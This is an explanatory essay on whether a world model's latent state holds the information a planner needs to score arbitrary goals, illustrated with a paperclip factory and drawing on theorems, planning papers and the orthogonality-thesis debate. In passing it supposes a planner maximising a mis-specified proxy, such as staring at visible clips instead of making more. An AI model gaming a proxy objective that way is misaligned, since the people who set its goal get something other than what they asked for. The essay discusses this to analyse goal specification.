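# Must a world model's latent state contain any goal a planner could be given?

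## Planners, world models and the goal of counting paperclips

A world model is a learned system that predicts how the world will change, given past observations and an agent's actions. Researchers in robotics, game playing and autonomous driving build such models so that a machine can plan by trying out actions in the model and carrying out only those that turn out well, as judged by a goal. In older planning programs, the programmer wrote the goal as a formula over explicitly stored facts, such as which piece stood on which square. Recent world models instead use vectors of numbers that training has shaped for prediction, and nobody has assigned a meaning to the individual entries. It is not obvious whether a planner can compute a particular goal from such a vector.

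### The parts of a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, list an encoder, a transition function, a reward predictor and, optionally, a decoder. The encoder takes an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, often along with earlier ones, and compresses it into a latent state $z_t$. The transition function takes a latent state and an action $a_t$ and returns a prediction of the next latent state:

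$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a state that the model predicts and that no camera has recorded. The reward predictor and the decoder are prediction heads, which are networks that take a latent state as input. The reward predictor outputs a number for how well the task is going, and the decoder outputs an image. Some models have neither.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model trained on recordings of simulated robots and other simple agents. Its encoder turns a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a latent state of 192 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and the transition function together, so that the predicted next latent state is close to the one the encoder produces from the actual next frame. With that objective alone, the encoder could map every image to the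 same vector, which would make prediction perfect but the model useless. A second term therefore forces the latent states to spread out. Neither term refers to a task, and the recordings contain no rewards.

### One step of planning

Suppose a fixed camera looks down on a small factory. A machine bends wire into paperclips, and a conveyor carries them to a gate, which drops them into either an open bin, where the camera can see them, or a box that a mechanical arm can seal. A planner controls the machine, the gate and the arm, and is instructed to maximise paperclips. The utility function $U$, which assigns each outcome a number, is the count of paperclips in the factory, wherever they are. $U$ depends on the state of the factory, but the planner has only latent states to work with, so it needs a readout, a function that estimates some quantity, here the count, from a latent state.

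The bin now holds 40 clips. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state, and the planner considers three sequences of actions. In sequence A, the machine runs and the gate sends twelve new clips to the bin. In B, the machine runs, the clips go into the box, and the arm seals it. In C, the machine stops. For each sequence, the planner applies the transition function once per action, feeding each prediction into the next step, until it reaches a final latent state $\hat z_H$, where $H$ is the number of actions. It then applies the readout to the three final states. If the readout has learned to count clips in view, it returns 52 for A and 40 for both B and C, although A and B produce the same number of clips. The planner carries out the start of A, takes a new image and plans again, a routine called model predictive control.

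Real planners evaluate far more than three sequences. Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the 30 with the best scores and centres the next random draw on those. On a block-pushing task, their planner repeats this up to 30 times, for a total of up to 9,000 sequences per decision. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a close relative, model predictive path integral control, which updates the draw from a weighted average of the sampled sequences. Gao and Xu's *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts each future latent state directly from the current one and the list of actions leading to it. This cuts prediction time from 19.7 seconds to 4.1 without changing the rule that scores the final latent state.

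Other planners use tree search, as many chess and Go programs do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system that searches a tree of imagined moves. Each pass starts from the current latent state and follows the tree down, favouring actions that have scored well or that the search has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, the transition function computes one new latent state, a head estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the average values along the path. MuZero makes 800 passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

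In all these methods, the goal enters only through the function that scores imagined latent states. It must run dozens, hundreds or thousands of times per decision, on situations that have not happened, so a person cannot do the scoring instead.

### How a goal gets into the planner

A goal is easiest to specify when every variable in the state has a known meaning, as in chess. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, planned with a simulator that implemented the rules of the game. The simulator kept the exact position and, when a line of play reached the end of the game, returned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A programmer can write such a scoring function before any training. Changing a line or two of code would make the program play for the largest number of surviving pawns instead. Similarly, if a factory's state were a database with a record for every paperclip, the utility function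 would count the records.

MuZero dropped the simulator and learned its own latent state, and with that the hand-written function went too. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and even at the end of an imagined game the score comes from the network and not from the rules. The difficulty is more than a missing label on each coordinate. Take any invertible matrix $M$, replace every latent state $z$ by $z' = Mz$, and adjust the transition function to match:

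$$\mathrm{pred}'(z', a) = M\,\mathrm{pred}(M^{-1}z', a)$$

The new model predicts exactly as well as the old one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) uses this fact in a proof about latent distances. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't determine the latent coordinates, and a formula that counted paperclips in one model would give meaningless results in the other. A programmer cannot write the formula in advance because the coordinates it would refer to have not yet been set.

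One way around this is to decode each imagined latent state into a picture and write the utility function over pixels. But no simple formula over pixels counts paperclips, so designers would have to train a counter on examples, and a picture of a sealed box doesn't show the paperclips inside. Designers can also carry a few known variables alongside the learned state. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026), the model predicts a ball's own state readings as well as image features. A hand-written utility function could use those readings, but this approach would help with paperclips only if someone had already installed a paperclip counter.

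A learned reward head replaces the formula with examples. People or the environment label recorded situations with rewards, and training fits a network that predicts the label from the latent state. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that first learns to predict video and then acquires a reward head from recordings labelled with rewards. It then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximise the head's output in imagined play. Its behaviour therefore depends on the head even though it does no search when it acts. Systems in the family that *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) extends do search when they act. They add up the predicted rewards along each imagined sequence, and a second network, the value network, estimates the reward after the last step.

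Training a reward head for the factory would mean paying people to count clips in several thousand recorded moments. The resulting head serves only that goal, and as Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out, changing the goal may require new goal-dependent parts even when the environment model can stay the same. Labels can also change what the model represents if they are used while it is still training. MuZero's rewards shape its latent state from the start, and Dreamer 4 keeps adjusting its transition model while the reward head trains. A head fitted to a frozen model can use only the information already in the model's latent state.

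The third method needs no rewards. The designer supplies a photograph of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner picks the action sequence whose predicted end lies nearest:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) notes that this method has become a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller, since it requires only a goal image. But a photograph is an awkward way to specify the goal of as many paperclips as possible, because it also fixes a particular full bin, the lighting and the position of the arm. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) calls goal images impractical to obtain for complex tasks and proposes a network that maps a written instruction to a target latent state. This makes the goal easier to specify, but the planner still measures distance in the same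 latent space.

Distance in that space can mislead a planner. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested one that had to move a ball to a goal, sometimes through a doorway into another room. When the planner scored positions by plain latent distance, it succeeded in only 6 of 25 trials that started in the opposite room, because a position just across the wall looks much like the goal. They then trained a small network to transform the latent states before the planner compared them, leaving the encoder and world model unchanged. Success rose to 24 of 25, so the model's predictions were already good enough and the original score had caused the failures. Sommer and Schilling's proof gives a reason to expect such failures. Unless two goals lie along the same line from the current latent state, some choice of $M$ stretches the space so that the farther goal becomes the nearer one, without reducing predictive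 accuracy.

### Present, readable and used

Specifying a goal with a reward head or a goal image assumes that the latent state carries the relevant information in a usable form. That assumption combines three separate conditions.

A quantity is present in the latent state $z$ if some function of $z$, however complicated, returns its correct value. The sealed box looks the same from above whether it holds twelve clips or none. If the latent state keeps no trace of the clips dropping in, both situations receive the same vector. This is aliasing, in which situations that differ in utility share a latent state. Every readout must return the same number for twelve clips as for none, so it is wrong by at least six clips in one of the two situations. A larger readout or a longer search cannot remove this error. The count could still be present if the latent state preserved some record of the earlier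 frames, even though the current image doesn't show it.

A quantity is readable if a readout of a stated complexity can compute it from the latent state. For example, the latent state may differ between a tangled heap of 40 clips in the open bin and a heap of 41, so the count is present, but a weighted sum of the state's entries may still be off by ten when a deeper network gets the count right. Maes and colleagues found a mild case of this when they trained probes, which are small readouts for testing what a frozen model's latent state contains. On the block-pushing task, estimates of the block's angle correlated with the true angle at 0.90 using weighted sums and 0.99 using a small neural network. In another task, the correlations for the rotation of a robot's gripper were far lower, at 0.12 with weighted sums and 0.21 with a small network. The images contained enough information for a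 better estimate, since the same kind of small network reached 0.92 on features from DINOv2, an image encoder with far more pretraining.

A planner uses a quantity if its score depends on that quantity. An engineer might fit an excellent readout for the number of clips in the bin while the planner still ranks futures by distance to a photograph. If the position of the arm accounts for most of that distance, a future with 60 clips gets nearly the same score as one with 40. The planner then chooses between them largely by where the arm ends up, and the count has almost no effect even though it is readable.

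*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated robot that stacks cubes. Success required the robot's hand to end within 2 cm of its target, but a linear readout of the hand's position from the latent state had a median error of 3.2 cm. Extra training on the hand's position reduced the error to 0.14 cm. Yet supervising the hand alone did not raise the success rate, which fell from 30.1% by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points. Supervising the hand and the cube together raised it by about five points. The planner used only latent distance, not the readout, and the extra training did not control how much a difference in hand position added to that distance.

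Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. For planners of this kind, the thesis applies only if the system can score imagined futures by the goal in question. Better prediction makes the imagined futures more accurate but does not by itself provide the score. The question is whether a model that predicts well must therefore hold in its latent states the information needed to count paperclips, including those in the sealed box, or to evaluate any other goal. If it need not, some combinations of goal and competence will exist only where someone has deliberately added the missing information, and a planner without that information will maximise something other than paperclips.

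## What a planner must be able to compute, and whether competence supplies it

When situations with different utilities share a latent state $z$, aliasing leaves the planner with one score for all of them. If the goal is to get as many paperclips as possible on average, the best score is the conditional expectation of utility given the latent state:

$$E[U \mid z] = \sum_s P(s \mid z)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the situations that produce $z$, and $P(s \mid z)$ is the probability of each given $z$. Suppose 40 clips lie in the open bin, and the sealed box is equally likely to hold twelve clips or none. The best score is then 46, although the true count is either 40 or 52. The planner only compares plans, so a readout could double every score or add five to each without changing any decision. But no readout can produce better choices on average than a ranking by $E[U \mid z]$.

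The same quantity limits how accurate a readout can be. For any readout $g$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(U-g(z))^2\big] = E\big[(U-E[U\mid z])^2\big] + E\big[(E[U\mid z]-g(z))^2\big]$$

The first part is the variation in utility among situations that share a latent state, and no readout can remove it. More labelled examples or a larger network can shrink the second part. The probabilities also depend on the factory's routine. A readout fitted to recordings in which the box was usually empty will undercount once a planner starts filling it.

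### A choice that costs one clip

Suppose the wire on the main spool may have a kink. The camera had a clear view of the spool a minute ago, but the latent state retains nothing from that view. Plan A uses the main spool, which yields 3 clips if the wire has a kink and 9 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and the model predicts the same final latent state for both. Plan B uses a spare spool and yields 7 clips either way.

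| | Kinked wire | Sound wire | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Plan B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Better plan in each case | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The planner scores A at 6 and B at 7, so it carries out B and gets 7 clips. A planner that could tell the two cases apart would use the spare spool when the wire had a kink and the main spool when it didn't, for an average of 8, so aliasing lowers the average by one clip per decision.

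The expected loss depends on the probability $q$ that the wire is sound. Plan A scores $3 + 6q$, so the planner switches to A once $q$ passes two thirds. The expected loss is $2q$ below that point and $4(1-q)$ above it, so it peaks at one and a third clips, where the two plans tie. Sometimes aliasing causes no loss. If plan B yielded only 2 clips, A would be the right choice with or without a kink. Similarly, if twelve clips may or may not already be in the box, the readout is off by six, but if no plan touches the box, the error is the same for every plan and doesn't change their ranking.

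The loss can be attributed to the latent state only because the earlier images showed the kink. If the kink had been out of the camera's view, no encoder could have preserved it, and the fix would have been to add another sensor.

Two recent theorems generalise the example. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments call for different actions in the same visible state, and the agent is close enough to optimal in both, then its memory on reaching that state must differ, on average, between the two. How close it has to be depends on how reliably and how soon good policies reach the state, and on how much worse the result is after a wrong action. With the two spools, a wrong choice loses at least two clips, so the theorem implies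 that any policy falling less than one clip short of the best, both with and without a kink, must have kept some trace of the wire's condition. Where one action is good enough in both environments, the theorem does not require the memory to differ.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, measures the loss with bets. Take two histories, meaning records of past images and actions, that end in the same image of a sealed box. In one, clips fell into the box earlier, and in the other they didn't. The agent bets on whether the camera will show clips after the arm tries to open the box, and the chance is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. An agent with the same memory in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half the time on average, whichever way it bets. An agent that kept the difference could win 90% of the time. The first agent gives up 44% of the success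 it could have had. More generally, if the two probabilities lie at least $\gamma$ above and below one half, and a fraction $p$ of the tests involve such a merged pair, the average loss as a share of the best achievable success is at least

$$p \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

If one test in ten is of this kind, the numbers above give a loss of at least 4.4%. Nayebi's bound holds whether or not the agent acts at random, and however its memory works.

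### Four apparent ways round the condition

Decoding each imagined latent state into a picture and counting the clips there cannot recover the number of clips if the latent state doesn't contain it. The counter works on pixels, but the decoder computes those pixels from $z$, so the two together are a larger readout of $z$. If two situations share a latent state, they also share a decoded picture, or the same random mixture of pictures if the decoder samples. For plan A, a decoder that samples might show 3 clips half the time and 9 the other half, and the counts would average 6, as before. Decoding can still make a quantity that is present in $z$ easier to read, since a counter trained on ordinary photographs may work on the decoded pictures.

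A counter outside the latent state does more. Suppose a sensor at the gate adds one to a tally $c$ whenever a clip passes. The planner now works from the pair $(z, c)$, and two situations that share $z$ may differ in $c$. If twelve clips have already gone into the box, the tally includes them even when $z$ doesn't. This escapes the condition on $z$ by giving the planner a larger state, to which the same condition then applies. Planning also requires a prediction of the tally, because no sensor can count clips that exist only in an imagined future:

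$$\hat c_{t+1} = \hat c_t + r(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

The function $r$ estimates from the imagined latent state how many clips the next action adds. If that state shows each clip crossing the gate, the tally stays right even after the box closes. But if the state doesn't distinguish kinked wire from sound wire, $r$ can do no better than add an average of 6 for plan A, and keeping a tally doesn't correct that prediction.

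A system that learns by trial and error in the real world does not need to score imagined futures. It carries out a plan, a person opens the box and counts, and the system records the result. The count is correct even if no latent state contains it. Whether this also solves the spool problem depends on what the system does with the result. If it files each result only under the latent state in which it chose the plan, it will learn that A averages 6 and B averages 7 and will settle on B. If the same spool stays in place for a week and the system also stores the count outside $z$, it can try A once, learn that it yields 3, and use B for the rest of the week. This escapes the condition because the stored count is a new observation. But every trial must be real, and no factory could carry out the thousands of action sequences that a planner may imagine for a single decision.

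A trained policy has the same limitation, even though it maps latent states directly to actions and scores nothing while it runs. As with Dreamer 4, the scoring took place during training. Yamin and colleagues note that two histories with the same memory state and goal produce the same distribution over actions. A policy that receives only $z$ must therefore choose the main spool equally often whether or not the wire has a kink, and the best it can average is still 7. Designers could instead train the policy on the full history and let the rewards shape its memory. The policy might then learn to keep track of the kink, but its memory would be a different latent state, built for this goal.

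Only the gate sensor and the repeated trials get around the problem, because both add information about paperclips that the latent state lacks. Decoding and policy training only change where or when the readout happens.

### The strong orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, defended a stronger version in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about alignment. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent also needs no special complication or defect, and that pursuing the goal is no harder than working out which policies would achieve it.

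The argument for the strong form uses a thought experiment in which an alien offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. They would need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. People would have no special difficulty with either question. They would build factories, do research where it helped, and keep themselves fed. Both are questions of fact whose answers don't depend on why somebody asks, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well as one that wanted the money.

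Arbital also lists goals that the thesis doesn't cover. One is to make the SHA512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a function that scrambles any data into 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a chosen result. Even a well-paid human couldn't make progress on this goal. Planning for a goal like this would be hard even if scoring were easy. A computer can hash the 192 numbers of a latent state almost instantly, but a small change in the plan would produce an unrelated hash, so the scores wouldn't help a search that works by refining its best candidates. The thesis also excludes self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals that specify a way of thinking as well as a result.

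AIXI-tl, another exception, is closer to learned world models. It is a theoretical design for an agent that predicts its inputs and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. Its goals can only be direct functions of its sense data, and Yudkowsky concedes that it would be hard to make it pursue large diamonds in the outside world. He doesn't consider this a counterexample, because the thesis requires only that some design can pursue the goal. But a planner whose latent state keeps only what the camera shows has much the same limitation. Rewarding it for clips in the sealed box wouldn't help, because it cannot answer the first of the two questions.

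Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted the thesis on efficiency grounds. The article reports that he thought there was a significant chance, though less than even, that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited resources. For example, he suggested that the people or systems supervising an agent's retraining might be able to check only goals that are direct functions of sense data. In the factory, this would mean labelling recordings by the clips in view because nobody can verify a label for the box.

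Christiano went further in the comments below the article. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter test, in which the efficiency gap vanishes as systems become more sophisticated, but he thought 99% confidence was too high even if the test required only 50% efficiency. He suggested that optimising sense data might be a core part of some useful algorithms, so redirecting them towards anything else would use a constant fraction of an agent's resources. He also suggested that the parts of a large system cannot all be independent of its goal. If only a tiny share of storage and communication carries information about the goal, the goal can guide behaviour only at a coarse scale, and complex goals will take somewhat more resources to pursue than simple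 ones.

Christiano didn't think such a gap would matter much in practice. In a toy race between two projects whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, he estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would still have a 48% chance of winning. He also expected the gap to be more likely to disadvantage human values than the goal of making paperclips. Another commenter objected that if the thesis covers whatever goals a capable agent can have, it is true by definition, and the interesting question is which goals those are.

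### The utility oracle and the cost of keeping everything

Critics with a background in machine learning reply that the thesis assumes a utility oracle, a function that exists from the start and assigns a consistent utility to any state of the world. They ask what this function would take as input. If it takes the agent's observations, its designers need to know in advance what a world full of paperclips looks like to the agent's sensors. The agent would also lose credit for any paperclips it looked away from, so it would do best to stare at a pile of them instead of making more. Replacing a camera could invalidate the whole function.

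If the input is the agent's internal state, clips out of view can still count. But as with MuZero's learned state, the designers could not write a formula for it in advance, and further learning could change the representations afterwards. The critics conclude that an agent with a complex goal in a complex world will have to learn its utility function from examples, though they admit they have no proof. A planner may then seek out futures that the learned function scores wrongly.

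Their second objection is that a world model, a planner and a utility function would be fully interchangeable only if the model kept every distinction that some possible goal might need. Storing and predicting all that information takes capacity, and most of it is useless for any one goal. At the other extreme, systems that learn from rewards alone keep only what helped to earn the reward, and a planner given a later goal cannot recover the rest. On this view, designers trade flexibility against efficiency, and nobody yet knows how steep the trade-off will be for very capable systems. The ordinary definition of a world model already allows it to leave information out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose, not every aspect of the environment.

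Defenders answer this objection by saying that the thesis concerns which agents somebody could design, and doesn't imply that a single agent, once built, can switch to any goal at run time. A paperclip maximiser could have a latent state designed around paperclips, and a stamp maximiser one designed around stamps, without either being able to do the other's job. Some critics accept this distinction and restrict their argument to the run-time claim.

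The answer successfully defends the thesis. Arbital explicitly makes the claim about the whole space of designs, and it cites mathematical descriptions of agents that work with any utility function. However, those agents are larger than their environments and need enormous computing power, so they can represent everything. A planner with a latent state of 192 numbers cannot, and whether it can take on a new goal depends on what it can compute at run time.

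The paid-alien argument is persuasive partly because it moves between the design-time and run-time claims. A person who accepts the alien's offer is an existing mind switching to a new goal at run time. The switch is easy because people already have a concept of paperclips and can open a box to look inside. The story shows that paperclips are a tractable goal for a mind that can represent them, which is enough for the design-time thesis, but it doesn't show that a frozen world model could make the same switch.

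### What competence at many goals forces into a model

Capable agents might still acquire the missing information without anyone adding it. An agent that can achieve many goals may have had to learn enough about its environment to handle further goals as well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see exactly which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A basic goal is to bring about one of a specified set of states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A full goal is a sequence of up to $n$ basic goals to be achieved in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance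 of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts a model from the agent's choices. Suppose the wire-bending machine produces a good clip with probability $P$ each time it runs. An experimenter offers the agent a goal with two branches. It can press a left button first and then succeed if a long series of runs yields at most $k$ good clips, or press a right button first and succeed if the series yields more than $k$. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier branch. As the experimenter raises $k$, the agent's choice switches from right to left, and the switch occurs near the number of good clips to expect. Dividing by the number of runs gives an estimate $\hat P$ of the machine's success rate. Repeating the procedure for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment, with an error of at most

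$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $P = 0.8$, goals are up to 101 steps deep and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the machine catches fire once in a thousand runs, the same formula allows an error nearly five times as large as the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about fires.

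Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the extracted model fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. It can always choose the best action without its choices revealing the underlying probabilities.

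The paper notes that an accurate model is in principle enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. This is the best case for thinking that competence supplies missing goals, but the objective has to be defined over the states in the theorem. If each state includes the number of clips in the box, then "eventually reach a state with at least 60 clips" is one of the goals the agent must already be good at, so the theorem assumes an agent that can recognise such states. If the states describe only the camera's view, so does the extracted model. The theorem shows how competence leads to knowledge of which states follow which, but it doesn't add distinctions that the states lack. The paper also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

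The sealed box raises the harder case, in which the agent cannot see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments, and to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Even an agent that receives the same observation in every state must have learned the true probabilities if it is competent at these goals. Such an agent can be competent because the goals have no deadline, so after its first choice it can act at random until it has completed all the attempts. It needs to know only which branch is more likely to succeed, and it may achieve a goal without finding out that it has.

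The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state, such as how many clips are in the box. Cifuentes observes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. So an agent can excel at making the camera show full bins without having learned anything about the box, unless the box's contents affect what the camera shows later.

Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion for agents whose competence is only an average over a set of tests. An agent with low average loss must preserve in memory the distinctions those tests depend on, but no theorem of this type can guarantee that it preserves any others. Even perfect betting may not reveal the probabilities a planner needs. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. An agent could thus bet correctly that plan A will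 yield 9 clips without its bets showing whether the chance is 60% or 90%. The planner needs to know which, because A is worth 6.6 clips at 60%, less than B, and 8.4 at 90%, more than B. Tests that compare each event with lotteries of known odds do require the agent to have accurate probabilities.

Real agents may not meet even the weaker assumptions everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that responds only to its current state and goal, and is not perfectly optimal, will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal. They argue for certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. They note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that don't matter to the task. A factory planner could be certified on running the machine,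 steering the gate and sealing the box, and still have no usable estimate of how many clips the box contains.

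## Which goals perfect prediction guarantees, and which it does not

Suppose the factory's world model has unlimited capacity, its training data cover every sequence of actions the planner could choose, and training reaches the lowest possible error. If its latent state still lacks the number of clips in the box, more data or a larger network won't help, and someone will have to add the count deliberately. Whether the count is missing depends on what the model has learned to predict.

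### Three kinds of latent state

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of latent state used in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Let $h$ be the history of observations and actions, $\phi$ the encoder, $z = \phi(h)$ the latent state, $a$ the next action and $r$ the reward it earns. A prime marks the next step, so $o'$ is the next observation and $z'$ the next latent state.

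| Latent state | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | $E[r \mid h,a] = R(z,a)$; $\;P(o' \mid h,a) = P(o' \mid z,a)$; $\;z' = \psi(z,a,o')$ |
| Self-predictive | $E[r \mid h,a] = R(z,a)$; $\;P(z' \mid h,a) = P(z' \mid z,a)$ |
| Value-sufficient | if $\phi(h_1) = \phi(h_2)$, then $Q^*(h_1,a) = Q^*(h_2,a)$ for every $a$ |

An observation-predictive state predicts the next reward and the next observation as well as the full history does. The function $\psi$ also updates this state from the new observation without using older ones. A self-predictive state predicts the next reward and the next latent state. A value-sufficient state only has to give the correct $Q^*$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards.

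Each kind implies the one below it. An observation-predictive state $z$ determines the probabilities of the next observation. The next latent state depends only on $z$, the action and that observation, so $z$ also determines the probabilities of the next latent state. A self-predictive state gives correct values, and working backwards from the end of a task shows this. At the last step, an action's value is its expected reward, which $z$ determines. One step earlier, it is the expected reward plus the expected value of the best action at the next latent state, and $z$ determines both. The same argument covers every earlier step.

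The reverse implications do not hold. Suppose a lamp on the factory wall stays green or red for minutes at a time and has no effect on production. Its colour helps predict the next image, so an observation-predictive state must include it. A self-predictive state can drop it, because neither the reward nor the rest of the latent state depends on it. A value-sufficient state can drop more. Suppose the machine will release five clips now and none later after one history, and none now and five later after another, regardless of which actions are taken. Both histories are worth five clips, so a value-sufficient state may merge them, but it then cannot predict the next reward.

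All three definitions refer to a particular reward. If the reward in training was the number of stamps produced, a self-predictive or value-sufficient state may contain nothing about paperclips. Without the reward condition, prediction alone guarantees very little about what a self-predictive state contains. An encoder that maps every history to the same constant meets the remaining condition, because a constant is always predictable. Maes and colleagues added a term to their training objective to prevent this collapse.

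Another safeguard, called stop-gradient, treats the actual next latent state as a fixed target during each update, so training can reduce the error only by moving the prediction towards the target. Ni and colleagues prove that with linear encoders and transition functions, this preserves the number of independent dimensions the encoder started with. In their tests on simulated robots, latent states of 50 numbers lost many of their independent dimensions without stop-gradient, and the agents earned less reward. But preventing collapse doesn't ensure that any particular quantity is kept in the latent state. A latent state made up only of the arm's joint angles varies a great deal and predicts itself perfectly if the angles respond only to motor commands, but it contains no information about paperclips. The term that Maes and colleagues added has the same limitation.

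Designers may still prefer to train agents to predict their own latent states if sensors are noisy, even though this guarantees less. When Ni and colleagues added up to 256 channels of noise to the robots' sensor readings, agents trained to predict observations got worse much faster than agents trained to predict their own latent states. But on 20 small grid worlds with clean observations and rare rewards, the agents that predicted observations did best.

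### Any goal that future observations can register

Without the reward condition, the other two conditions on an observation-predictive state still give predictive sufficiency, meaning that the latent state predicts future observations as well as the full history does under every action sequence. The state therefore also determines the expected value of any function of those observations.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $z_0$ be the current latent state and $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ a plan. The probability of a particular series of images $o_1, \dots, o_H$ is the product of the probability of each image given everything before it. The observation condition lets us replace "everything before it" with the latent state at that moment, and the update condition lets us compute that latent state from the one before:

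$$P(o_1,\dots,o_H \mid h, a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{H-1} P(o_{k+1} \mid z_k, a_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = \psi(z_k, a_k, o_{k+1})$$

The history affects the right-hand side only through $z_0$. For any function $f$ of the images, the expected value is then

$$E[f \mid h, a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}] = \sum_{o_1,\dots,o_H} f(o_1,\dots,o_H)\prod_{k=0}^{H-1} P(o_{k+1} \mid z_k, a_k)$$

which depends only on $z_0$ and the plan. Nothing in the argument restricts $f$, so somebody can choose it after training has ended. It might be the number of clips in the bin at the end, the number that crossed the gate, or the number of times the lamp turned red. The result concerns presence only. The sum may have more terms than any computer could add up, and how easily a readout can find the answer is a separate matter.

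A predictively sufficient state would have to include the kink in the wire. Plan A puts either 3 or 9 clips in front of the camera depending on the kink, so a state without it would predict the images less well than the full history does. The encoder has to keep the kink throughout, even if the machine doesn't start for another minute and a latent state could predict the next image perfectly without it. The update condition requires each later latent state to follow from the previous one and the new images, and those images won't show the kink again in time to predict the clips.

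The function $f$ can also depend on every image in the series, not just the last. In sequence B, for example, it can count the twelve clips as they fall into the box. A planner that scores only the last imagined state may miss this count, because that state only needs to keep information that affects later images.

### A box that nothing will open

Suppose the arm welds the box shut and bolts it to the floor, and nothing in the factory can open, weigh or shake it. In one history twelve clips fell in before the welding, and in the other none did. Whatever the planner does next, any given series of camera images is as likely after one history as after the other. An encoder can therefore give both histories the same latent state without predicting any worse. It still satisfies the observation and update conditions, but no readout from that state can recover the number of clips.

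As before, this does no harm if no plan affects the box, but it does harm when an action can change the contents without revealing them. Suppose the arm can unbolt the box and push it down a chute into a furnace that the camera doesn't cover, and the cleared floor space lets the machine make five extra clips. Burning an empty box gains five clips, and burning a full one loses a net seven. If the two cases are equally likely, burning the box loses one clip on average, so a planner that can't tell them apart leaves the box alone and gains nothing. Even after perfect training on images, it misses the average gain of two and a half clips that it would get by remembering the contents and burning only empty boxes.

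Some goals depend on a total from the past. Suppose a truck empties the bin every night, and the clips it has taken away have no further effect on what the camera sees. A model can then predict perfectly without keeping a count of those clips in its latent state. The planner doesn't need the count to make as many clips as possible, but it does need it to bring total production to exactly 10,000 and then stop. It cannot tell when to stop if its latent state doesn't distinguish 9,000 clips from 10,000. If a wall display showed the camera the running total, the latent state would have to include that total, because the model would need it to predict the digits.

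Other differences never reach a sensor. Clips made from two batches of wire might look identical in the factory, but clips from one batch snap the first time somebody uses them, long after they leave. Nothing in the sensor history distinguishes the batches, so no encoder can tell them apart.

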